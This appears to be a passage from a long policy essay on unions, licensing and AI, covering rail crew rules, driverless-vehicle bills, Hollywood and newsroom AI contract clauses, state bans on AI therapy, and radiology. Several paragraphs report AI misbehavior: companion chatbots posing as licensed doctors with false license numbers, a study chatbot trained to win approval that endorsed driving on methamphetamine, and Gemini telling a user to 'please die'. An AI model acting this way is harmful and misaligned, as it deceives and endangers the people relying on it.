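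Both parties have supported the rule. The Trump administration defended a regulation that the Biden administration had written, and the engineers' union, BLET, thanked Trump for the victory. In May 2026 a Republican-led House committee voted 54 to 11 to add a two-person requirement to a major transportation bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that Trump had endorsed the measure while seeking union support for the midterm elections. Railroads and other businesses say the wider package of rail safety measures would cost them billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

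### Human operators in driverless vehicles

The Teamsters, a union with about 1.3 million members, represents many truck and delivery drivers. Since 2023 it has campaigned for laws requiring a person in self-driving vehicles. Its first large attempt was California's Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a trained human operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The industry's trade association replied that computers make fewer mistakes than human drivers (Fortune, 2023).

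AB 316 passed both houses by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2023. He said the state's motor vehicle department already had the authority to regulate these trucks, and he told the labor agency to study how to soften the effect on jobs. The Teamsters tried again with AB 2286, which they presented as protecting both middle-class jobs and motorists (Teamsters, 2024). Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 on similar grounds. A narrower successor on commercial deliveries, AB 33, passed the Assembly in 2025. Its supporters noted that the trucking company Aurora had recently put people back in its driverless trucks, EVMagz reported. Aurora said it did so at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, not because its system needed help.

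In Massachusetts the union supported a bill to require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. It opposed a rival bill backed by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A Waymo official told legislators that 25 states had passed laws like Waymo's bill and that the company could not operate in any state without one, according to The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025). The bill would also have stopped cities from banning driverless cars. Boston city councilors were meanwhile considering an ordinance that would require a human safety operator and a study of the effects on the city.

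Union witnesses in Massachusetts made arguments about both safety and jobs. A delivery driver said that when a ball rolls into the street, he knows a child may follow (Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025)). A driver for a health center described checking that frail passengers were secure before setting off. The need for such checks is a good reason to send an attendant with frail passengers, but not to put an operator in every taxi. A Boston labor leader warned that driverless vehicles could displace 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars*.

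New York legislators considered a truck bill much like California's. The Teamsters (2024) said the New York bill would protect hundreds of thousands of jobs. According to the sponsor's figures, published by the New York State Senate, the state's whole trucking industry had 270,000 jobs, but there were only about 58,300 heavy-truck drivers. The bill would directly protect only the drivers' jobs.

The Teamsters have been much better at blocking bills than at passing them. Two Texas bills to require human operators died in 2025, when Aurora was already running trucks between Dallas and Houston, according to The Dallas Express. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) reported that unions helped stall bills favorable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states in 2026, including New York. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on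 autonomous vehicle bills* reports that the union also helped defeat such bills in Minnesota, Missouri and Washington. The union only has to keep a bill from passing when a company needs a new law to operate, but it needs a majority in both houses and a governor willing to sign to restrict driverless vehicles that are already legal.

### How safe driverless cars are

The best crash data come from Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares the crashes that Waymo must report to the federal government with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, after adjusting for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury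 and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. There were so few serious-injury crashes that the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

Waymo employees wrote the study, although anyone can check much of the underlying data. They also helped write a separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used liability claims instead of police reports and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Average rates can also hide particular failures. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

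We can infer little about deaths from these data. Roughly 1.2 Americans die in crashes per 100 million miles driven. Driverless vehicles had covered 360 million miles by 2026, according to the report that Pluribus News cites, and at the ordinary rate we would expect only about four deaths over that distance. We can infer even less about heavy trucks, which take longer to stop and do most of their driving on highways. Waymo's record makes it hard to defend a human-operator rule for its taxis on safety grounds, but it does not settle whether such a rule is justified for trucks.

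### Telling a safety rule from a staffing rule

Safety is a good reason to keep a worker who does something useful that the machine does badly or not at all. A conductor who can set a hand brake or uncouple cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing is protecting people as well as earning a wage. As the machine improves, the safety argument weakens, but the union still has reason to defend the job. It will probably keep using the safety argument because legislators and courts respond to it. In Yandle's terms, the union is then both the bootlegger, who gains from a rule, and the Baptist, who defends it on principle, so its motives are little help in judging whether the rule is sound.

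A sound safety rule should let an employer prove safety in some other way, as the arbitrators of 1963 did with the dead-man control. It should change or end when the evidence changes. The person it requires should also be able to prevent the accidents it is meant to prevent, and having someone in the seat is not always enough. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone.

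The 2024 crew rule does fairly well by these standards. A railroad can seek approval for a one-person train, and the conductor has real work to do in an emergency. But the largest railroads run no one-person trains on their main lines, so they have no record of their own to show that one person is as safe as two. The exemption's practical value will depend on how the FRA treats the first serious application. The rule has no expiry date, although railroads that win approval must report their safety data every year and the agency can revise the rule. The main rail union, SMART-TD, wants less flexibility and argues in *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum* for a statute rather than "a reversible rule." Its preference is understandable because it has seen one administration drop the requirement, but a statute would be harder to change if automatic braking made the conductor unnecessary.

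California's AB 316 was closer to a pure staffing rule. No company could have won an exemption by showing that its trucks were safe, even though the state already had a permit system for driverless vehicles on public roads. The bill required the motor vehicle department to report after about five years of testing and recommend whether to keep the requirement for human operators. But the report had to cover employment in trucking as well as safety, so legislators could have kept the operators even if the trucks had proved safer without them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, the Massachusetts bill would effectively have forbidden driverless rides, which makes it even harder to defend as a safety measure.

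Unions can reply that this test is unfair, because workers pressed for independent evidence and it came late. The railroad record partly supports them. The arbitrators ordered a joint study of trains with and without firemen only after the unions had fought for four years. In 2016 the FRA admitted that it had not collected enough data to say whether crew size affected safety. Federal accident investigators had to ask it to record how many people were in the cab when a train crashed. The railroads then cited the lack of data as a reason not to regulate. Workers also see near misses that never reach an accident database.

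That reply is a good argument for a temporary rule while someone collects the evidence, but a weaker one for a permanent rule, because the workers who testify remember the accidents that a second person prevented and have little reason to look for cases in which the second person made no difference. It also applies poorly to driverless taxis, since the government already requires the companies that run them to report crashes, but it applies much better to heavy trucks. A law could require human operators in those trucks for a fixed number of miles, require publication of every crash and every time the operator had to take over, and then expire unless the results were bad. This would answer the unions' complaint about missing evidence, though it would not guarantee anyone a job afterwards.

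## Writers and actors: bargaining over generative AI since 2023

Hollywood's writers and actors could not plausibly claim that a film made with AI would endanger anyone, so they had little hope of winning safety laws like the rail unions'. Instead, in 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike for 148 days and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for 118. Both wanted more money from streaming services and limits on generative AI. The contracts they won were among the first in any industry with detailed rules on generative AI.

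Lucky timing helped the writers. Their contract expired in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, so they could strike over AI before the studios depended on it. Cinema musicians, by contrast, bargained with theaters that were already buying sound equipment.

Writers and actors also had unusual leverage. Almost everyone who writes or acts for the big studios belongs to their unions, which forbid members to work for companies that have not signed their contracts. The studios bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), so one strike can stop most scripted production in the country.

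A well-known actor is hard to copy without permission, because audiences pay to see that actor's face and many states let people sue over commercial use of their likeness. Extras have much less protection. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, studios wanted to scan extras, pay them for half a day and use the scans for any purpose. The AMPTP denied this and said its proposal covered only the film the extra was hired for.

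Writers can't withhold a famous likeness as star actors can, but their employers depend on copyright. The US Copyright Office does not register text that software produced without a human author, so a studio that films an AI-generated script may struggle to stop others from copying the script. This gives studios a reason to keep human writers, though perhaps only a few.

### What the 2023 contracts require

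The writers had asked for a ban on scripts written by AI and on using their scripts to train it. The AMPTP offered annual meetings about new technology. The final contract, which 99% of voting members approved according to Michigan Public (2023), does not ban either practice outright. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the union's guide for members, explains that AI cannot be a writer and that its output is not "literary material," the contract's term for a writer's work. A company must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and it cannot make them use AI. Writers may use AI if the company consents, and the law firm Perkins Coie notes that the result still counts as the writer's own work.

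These definitions determine what writers are paid. Suppose a studio pays $150,000 for an original screenplay and $50,000 for a rewrite, and it hires a writer to fix a script generated by a model. Without the clause, the studio could call the job a rewrite and save $100,000. Under the contract, the writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay, so the studio owes the full fee and the machine's draft cannot reduce the writer's credit. But the clause covers only AI material not previously published or exploited. A studio that adapted a published novel written by AI could apparently still treat the novel as source material.

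The clause protects the pay for a writing job but does not guarantee that there will be as many jobs. Another part of the 2023 contract does more to protect the number of jobs by requiring most television series to employ between three and six writers, depending on the number of episodes. This staffing rule would still apply if AI let two people do the work.

The actors' contract deals mainly with digital replicas, computer-made copies of a real performer's voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) sets out when a producer needs consent and how much the producer must pay. For example, a producer might want to scan an actor who earns $1,200 a day, close to the union minimum in 2024, on a day when she has no other work on the film. The producer must normally give her 48 hours' notice, get her signature on a separate or clearly marked consent,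 and pay her $1,200 for the day.

The producer later decides to use her replica in a new scene that she never filmed. It needs her consent again, with a "reasonably specific description" of the use. It must then estimate how many days she would have worked in person and pay her for them. For three days, it owes her $3,600, which counts as wages. The scene can also earn her residuals, the payments actors receive when a film is reused. The producer owes nothing extra for using the replica in a scene she did perform. To use it in a sequel, the producer would need fresh consent and a new deal, even though, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains, the employer legally owns the replica.

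The producer therefore saves nothing on the actor's wages by using her replica, unless it underestimates the three days she would have worked. It can still save on locations, sets and crew. The makeup artist and camera operator who would have worked those days get nothing under this clause.

Requiring consent also protects stars more than unknown actors. An actor who needs the job may find it hard to refuse a scan, and a producer can often find another actor who will agree to one. Such doubts may help explain why only 78% of voting members approved the contract.

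The 2023 terms were much looser on "synthetic performers," AI-generated characters that resemble no identifiable person. A producer that used one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any." On training data, the actors' union settled for regular meetings about possible payment. The writers and the studios each reserved their legal rights, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, and so left the question to the courts.

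### The 2026 renewals

In 2026, both unions signed contracts without striking, for four years instead of the usual three. The WGA kept its 2023 terms on AI and added one on training. If a company licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the union in writing and, on request, discuss the license, including any payment to writers. The union's main gain was at least $321 million for its health fund, which was running short partly because fewer writers had jobs. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* reported 4,738 votes, compared with about 8,500 in 2023.

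SAG-AFTRA changed more, and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several fixes to the 2023 contract. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary film footage, so the new terms cover replicas made without a scan. From July 2027, new productions will need a performer's consent before using a replica for dubbing into another language. Studios must now pay at least the minimum day rate plus residuals for a replica they did not create, such as one an actor owns and licenses.

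The most important fix may be the ban on using replicas during a strike for work the actor could have refused. Under the old terms, a studio could keep using a replica if the actor had given specific consent before the strike began. With enough of these consents, studios could have kept producing without the actors, just as the employers of New York's printers could publish without them in 1974.

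The union had wanted producers who used synthetic performers to pay into a fund what a human would have earned. The proposal, known as the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, resembled the musicians' levy on records. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios refused because they saw synthetic performers as still hypothetical. They agreed instead not to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human and a digital replica of one. The contract does not define the phrase. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award more than the human actor's wage. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the process to take about a month, a delay that would inconvenience a producer who has already booked a studio. The first few awards will probably determine whether arbitration deters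 producers from using synthetic performers.

The actors' new clause on training data is similar to the writers' and has the same weakness, since it requires studios to talk but not to pay. It applies only when a studio licenses performances for money to an unaffiliated company training a publicly available system. A studio that trained its own private model would not have to notify anyone under this clause.

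Members approved the actors' contract with 91.4% in favor, Screen Daily reported. About 19% of eligible voters took part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), half the turnout of 2023. These votes show little sign that members are growing more militant about AI. The drop in turnout does not mean that actors have stopped caring about it, because a contract that ends a long strike attracts more interest than a routine renewal.

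Little public evidence shows how well the 2023 film and television clauses have worked. The meetings at which studios tell SAG-AFTRA about their use of AI are confidential. The union has acted more visibly in video games, which have a separate contract. In May 2025 it filed a federal charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games for putting an AI version of Darth Vader's voice into *Fortnite* without bargaining. The family of James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had agreed to the replica, but the union objected that its members also earned money by imitating that voice. Individual consent cannot protect performers who lose work to a replica of someone else.

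### From contracts to state law

California turned parts of the actors' contract into law less than a year after members approved it. In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. AB 2602 makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a digital replica replace work the performer would have done in person, lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the replica's uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union contract covering replicas. The union had negotiated the same phrase in its contract. AB 1836 requires the estate's permission for most commercial uses of a performer's replica for 70 years after the performer's death.

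AB 2602 mainly helps people outside the union, but members also gain, because non-union actors would be cheaper to hire if they could sign away their likeness for nothing. The big studios had already accepted similar terms, so the law probably changed little for them. Twelve days after signing it, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that SAG-AFTRA had also supported.

The unions' federal bill has moved more slowly. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would make online platforms remove unauthorized ones. Senators from both parties introduced it in July 2024 and again in April 2025, when YouTube and OpenAI endorsed it. Congress had passed neither version by the end of 2025. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would remove lawful parody and criticism to avoid being sued. The 2025 version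 would also preempt many state laws on replicas, but not those that existed on January 2, 2025, which include California's two.

### Journalists' contracts

Journalists provide better evidence on enforcement. Politico's contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools and human oversight of the tools' output. In 2024 the company launched two products without following those rules, one that published live summaries of political events and one that wrote reports for subscribers. The union, which represents about 260 journalists there according to the CWA, filed grievances that August. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that both products violated the contract (The NewsGuild, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025). Politico later agreed to shut both down (union statement, *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The clauses worked, but the ruling took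 15 months, which is a long time for an AI product.

Other contracts give reporters control over their names but not over the AI tool. The newspaper chain McClatchy uses a system built on Anthropic's Claude to repackage its reporters' stories. At the Sacramento Bee, whose contract has AI provisions, reporters withhold their bylines from these versions. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that a non-union McClatchy paper in Pennsylvania keeps the reporter's name on them, with a note about AI. Both papers still publish the AI versions. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories, but the union wants the promise to cover copy editors and photographers too, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026).

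The largest dispute is at the New York Times, where the Times Guild represents more than 1,500 staff. The guild's contract expired on February 28, 2026. It wants disclosure when the paper uses AI, the right for staff to remove their bylines, human oversight of all AI use, and a share of revenue from licensing staff work to AI companies. Columbia Journalism Review reports that management rejected or changed most of these proposals in April. The paper's editorial rules already ban unsupervised use of generative AI in the newsroom, but managers did not want that rule in the contract because the technology is changing quickly. ProPublica's management gave a similar reason after its staff held a one-day strike over AI and other issues.

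The argument about flexibility is reasonable, since nobody knows what these tools will do in four years. But the unions want a contract because management can change its own policy whenever it likes, whereas at Politico an arbitrator could hold the company to what it had agreed. In May the Times told Fox News that the union had gone 225 days without answering its wage offer (*New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract*). Guild members were still protesting on September 17, when they handed out fliers at the paper's anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). A separate union of Times programmers and other technical staff has filed grievances over software that it says uses AI to monitor their performance.

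The licensing money would not replace many salaries. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. If staff won a quarter of $20 million, 1,500 people would get about $3,300 each. Even so, in October 2026 the writers', actors', directors' and musicians' unions filed a brief supporting the Times in its copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Unions and employers both want AI companies to pay for training data, but they will then have to fight over who receives the payment.

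In November 2026, 94% of the unionized Reuters journalists who voted authorized a strike. Management had rejected proposals for human oversight, compensation for jobs lost to AI and a share of licensing revenue, according to The NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). Three weeks after the vote, the two sides reached a tentative deal that included AI protections (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*). Reuters's customers pay for speed, and the credible threat of a strike seems to have moved management after a year of talks.

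### Falling employment

Work in film and television has shrunk since the 2023 strikes. The WGA counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in Los Angeles, recorded 36,792 days of location shooting in 2022 and 19,694 in 2025.

AI is unlikely to have caused most of this. Investors began to demand profits from streaming services in 2022, so studios ordered fewer shows. The cable network FX, which keeps a widely used count, found 599 scripted series in the United States in 2022 and 516 in 2023, before studios used generative AI much. The strikes then halted production for months, which lowered the 2023–24 figures. Other states and countries also attracted filming with tax breaks. That helps explain the empty locations in Los Angeles, but not the loss of writing jobs, since a writer in Los Angeles can work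 on a series filmed in Budapest.

The unions have acted as though tax breaks matter a great deal. In 2026 the directors' union, the DGA, won a promise from studio executives to lobby for a federal tax incentive for film and television. It also renewed a 2023 rule requiring directors' work to be done by a person.

AI may still be slowing the recovery. The Animation Guild and other groups commissioned a survey of 300 entertainment executives, published in 2024, in which three-quarters said AI tools had helped their divisions cut, shrink or merge jobs. These groups were campaigning against AI, and the question did not measure how many jobs were lost. Still, the survey suggests that losses would appear first in work such as animation and visual effects, which the writers' and actors' contracts mostly do not cover.

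Even perfect enforcement would not prevent a fall of this kind, because the contracts govern only how the companies that signed them use AI. They do not require those companies to make any particular number of shows. They also do not limit how capable AI becomes, since AI developers did not sign them, and they do not bind someone who makes a film with AI at home and posts it online. Under the actors' 2026 contract, the union may ask for a meeting about terms if the big studios start producing "vertical" dramas, short episodes made for phones, on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for actors negotiating on their own. Writers and actors could lose out if audiences switch to cheap AI video from producers who have never signed a union contract, much as the stonecutters did when their work moved to non-union plants.

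## Doctors, nurses, therapists and lawyers: protection by license

Occupational licensing applies to everyone who does business in the state, not only to employers that have signed a union contract. A company that sells psychotherapy or legal advice without licensed staff may be breaking the law even if its customers are happy, and therapists and lawyers do not have to strike to stop it.

Licensed professionals also often help enforce the ban on unlicensed practice. Many states leave licensing to a board made up mostly of the profession's members. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practicing dentists. When people without dental licenses began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. But in February 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applies to a board run by practicing members of the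 profession unless the state actively supervises it.

### LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar

Lawyers tried to use licensing rules to block software long before chatbots. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that produced wills and leases, because Texas law reserved such work for lawyers. Within months the legislature legalized such programs, as long as they carried a clear notice that they were not a substitute for a lawyer.

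A similar dispute in North Carolina lasted much longer. LegalZoom sells legal documents online, using software that fills in a template from the customer's answers to questions. The State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, cleared the company to operate in 2003 but turned against it in 2008, according to ABA Journal's *LegalZoom resolves $10.5M antitrust suit against North Carolina State Bar*. North Carolina already let people sell blank forms and fill them in for customers. LegalZoom's software went further, and after four years of litigation no court had ruled on whether that counted as practicing law.

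In June 2015, four months after the ruling on the dental board, LegalZoom filed a federal antitrust suit seeking $10.5 million from the State Bar. The two sides settled in October through a consent judgment in North Carolina Superior Court, *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015). The State Bar agreed that the website was not practicing law as long as LegalZoom met certain conditions. A North Carolina lawyer had to review every blank template, including each clause that might appear in the finished document. LegalZoom had to let customers see the template or the document before they paid, and tell them that the forms were no substitute for a lawyer's advice. It could not disclaim liability or make customers sue in another state. Both sides promised to support a bill on the same subject, which the legislature passed in 2016.

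Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won* concluded that LegalZoom had gotten nearly everything it wanted, since the company said its lawyers were already reviewing the forms. LegalZoom also said that the State Bar had refused the same terms in 2011. The antitrust suit probably helped change the State Bar's position, though its president-elect, Mark Merritt, also mentioned strong encouragement from legislators. *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action* (Rawlings, 2016) reports that some legislators had asked for specific examples of the harm that a ban would prevent.

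Real estate lawyers opposed the deal. They argued that a customer would have no malpractice claim against the lawyer who had reviewed the template, and that seeing a document in advance is little help to someone who can't understand it. They also feared for small-town lawyers with general practices, who depend on wills and house sales for their income. Merritt replied that many people could not afford a lawyer or find one nearby, and that lawyers should not block technology that helps these people.

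The settlement did little to protect lawyers' jobs. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends ten hours reviewing a template for a will, and 10,000 people buy it. The review costs 30 cents per customer. If the lawyer instead had to spend 20 minutes on each finished will, the review would cost $100 per customer and take about 3,300 hours, most of a year's work for two lawyers. Any law that requires a professional to approve a machine's work has to specify how often, and that frequency largely determines both the price and the number of jobs.

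### Laws on AI nurses and therapists

Nurses in Oregon became alarmed after a company called Hippocratic AI advertised software that could talk to patients by phone for $9 an hour, compared with $90 for a nurse. Travis Nelson, a nurse and Democratic state representative, responded with a one-page bill on nursing titles. The Oregon Nurses Association backed it, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and the president of the American Nurses Association spoke for it at a hearing. There was little evidence of harm, and supporters mostly warned that patients might be confused. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon lawmakers seek to specify only humans can be nurses* (2025), the national association's president also described a demonstration in which an AI product suggested that a poor diabetic woman eat at Chipotle.

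The resulting law protects nurses' titles much better than their jurisdiction over the work. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) bars nonhuman entities from using eight titles, such as "registered nurse" and "certified nursing assistant." The Senate substituted this list for a general ban on the title "nurse," so a company can apparently still sell an "AI nurse," although people often describe the law as reserving that word for humans. The text sets no penalty of its own, and it does not stop a hospital from using software to make the phone calls that a nurse used to make.

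The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, protects the work of therapy itself by barring anyone from offering it to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes if they keep "full responsibility" for what it produces. They may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect emotions or write a treatment plan that they have not reviewed. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy are exempt.

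The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL) initiated the bill, which passed the state Senate 56 to 0. In its press release, NASW-IL (2025) thanked the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the state's medical society for their support. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, was unusually open about the economic motive. In *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), it praised the law for protecting both patients and "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers."

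The social workers offered shocking examples of harm, but few involved therapy products. They reported that a chatbot had approved of using methamphetamine before driving a cab. That story probably comes from a 2024 experiment by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, in which the driver was a simulated user and the researchers had trained the chatbot to win users' approval. An action alert from NASW Illinois cited a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot, and a user whom Google's Gemini told to "please die." The boy had been using a role-playing companion, and Gemini is a general-purpose assistant. These cases are good reasons to regulate companions and general-purpose assistants, but a law about services that offer therapy may not cover them.

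Similar laws spread quickly. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counted seven states by November: Nevada and Illinois, which acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ in scope. Tennessee's prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), while Maine's covers the therapy itself.

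Vermont's law has the most useful exceptions. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets researchers test AI therapy in approved studies and lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized. A developer with a good product therefore has some way to show that it works and sell it, as a sound safety rule should allow. Both private parties and the attorney general can sue companies that break the law.

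### Chatbots that claim to have a license

Some chatbots pretend to be doctors. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, because one had posed as a licensed doctor. Reporters then tested ten popular companion and role-playing services, and characters on five gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers (White, 2026, *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. These results support a ban on impersonation much more strongly than a ban on medical information.

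New York's legislature considered both ideas in one bill, S7263. According to the law firm Dechert, the original version would have barred chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed person may give, and would have let users sue. It covered doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, cited false license numbers and cases of harm. The sponsors' memo also cited warnings by the American Psychological Association, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

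Gonzalez said that users could still ask a chatbot for general advice. Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the bill covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess where information ended and professional practice began. The critics had a point, because a tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give wants a substantive answer, and a chatbot can give one without pretending to be a lawyer. Clark's *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, also opposed the bill.

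The sponsors then narrowed the bill. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would bar an operator from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, and a disclaimer would be no defense. The attorney general, rather than users, would bring cases and could seek up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user had deliberately evaded its safeguards.

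Even that version stalled, returning to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025). It was easier to win protection for children than for 14 licensed fields at once. In October Governor Kathy Hochul signed a different chatbot law, which prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a child (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

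### Radiologists, ten years after the forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years later, radiologists are scarce and very well paid. Their average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. In *Works in Progress* in 2025, Deena Mousa cited a lower average of $520,000 from a survey, up 48% since 2015, or about 9% after inflation. Mousa also reported that US training programs offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year. *Embracing the Potential of AI in Radiology*, published by Diagnostic Imaging in November 2026, still described staff shortages and rising numbers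 of scans. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners but do not interpret the images.

AI does much more in radiology than it did in 2016. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumors, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and in some cases draft an interpretation. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about analyzing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

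The license probably explains only part of this. For most of the decade AI could not do the whole job, which includes talking to other doctors, performing procedures and comparing scans with patients' histories. Demand also grew, as it did for the compositors who ran Linotypes. Because of the license, hospitals that bought the software still needed a doctor to take responsibility for the result. But like a land surveyor's license, it does not fix the number of jobs. If AI let each radiologist handle twice as many scans while the number of scans grew by half, hospitals would need a quarter fewer radiologists. Radiologists have had no reason yet to organize against AI, so their case is little guide to how they would react if jobs became scarce.

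### AI drafts, a human signs

Most of these rules let AI prepare the work but require a licensed person to approve it, and that person can lose the license if the work is bad. California applied the idea to health insurers in 2024 by requiring a doctor to review AI decisions to deny coverage.

This bargain has advantages for the public. Patients and clients often can't tell good advice from bad until it is too late. A named professional gives them someone to complain about or sue, while a chatbot has no license that can be revoked. During the debate over Oregon's bill, William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, asked who gets sued if an AI system is wrong.

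The protection depends on whether the person who signs can catch the errors. Wu argues that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognize when the machine is wrong. A trainee who has always had AI's answer on the screen may never learn to do that. A doctor under pressure to approve hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely, and would then be there mainly to take the blame.

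The bargain also costs money, and some people go without help as a result. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans received too little or no help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Therapists are scarce too. NASW-IL calls the idea that AI can fill the gap "a dangerous myth," which is a more confident claim than the evidence supports. In a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, 210 adults with mental health problems received either a chatbot called Therabot or a place on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the chatbot group. The trial was short, and the researchers monitored the conversations, so it doesn't show that a company could safely release such a product without supervision. It does suggest that a permanent ban could keep effective treatment from people who have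 no therapist.

Illinois' ban on AI therapy can't keep residents from using other chatbots. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* reports that more people are already turning to AI for mental health support. A resident who can't buy a specialized therapy app can still describe a panic attack to a general-purpose assistant, which may be less suitable. Because a clinic has an address and a license to protect, the law is better at stopping it from replacing its therapists, which may matter most for therapists' jobs.

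Bans on falsely claiming to be licensed are easy to justify because they don't burden honest users. A ban on unlicensed help is justified where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, but it should allow products that have been shown to work, as Vermont's does. States can also loosen their rules. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from a company called Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. If such trials go well, doctors will find it harder to argue that safety requires their approval.

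### Could programmers or mathematicians get a license?

Programmers have already had the chance to be licensed, and very few wanted it. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, opposed licensing in 2000 because it thought the step was premature and would not make software more reliable. The national council that writes engineers' licensing exams introduced one for software in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the council discontinued it in 2019.

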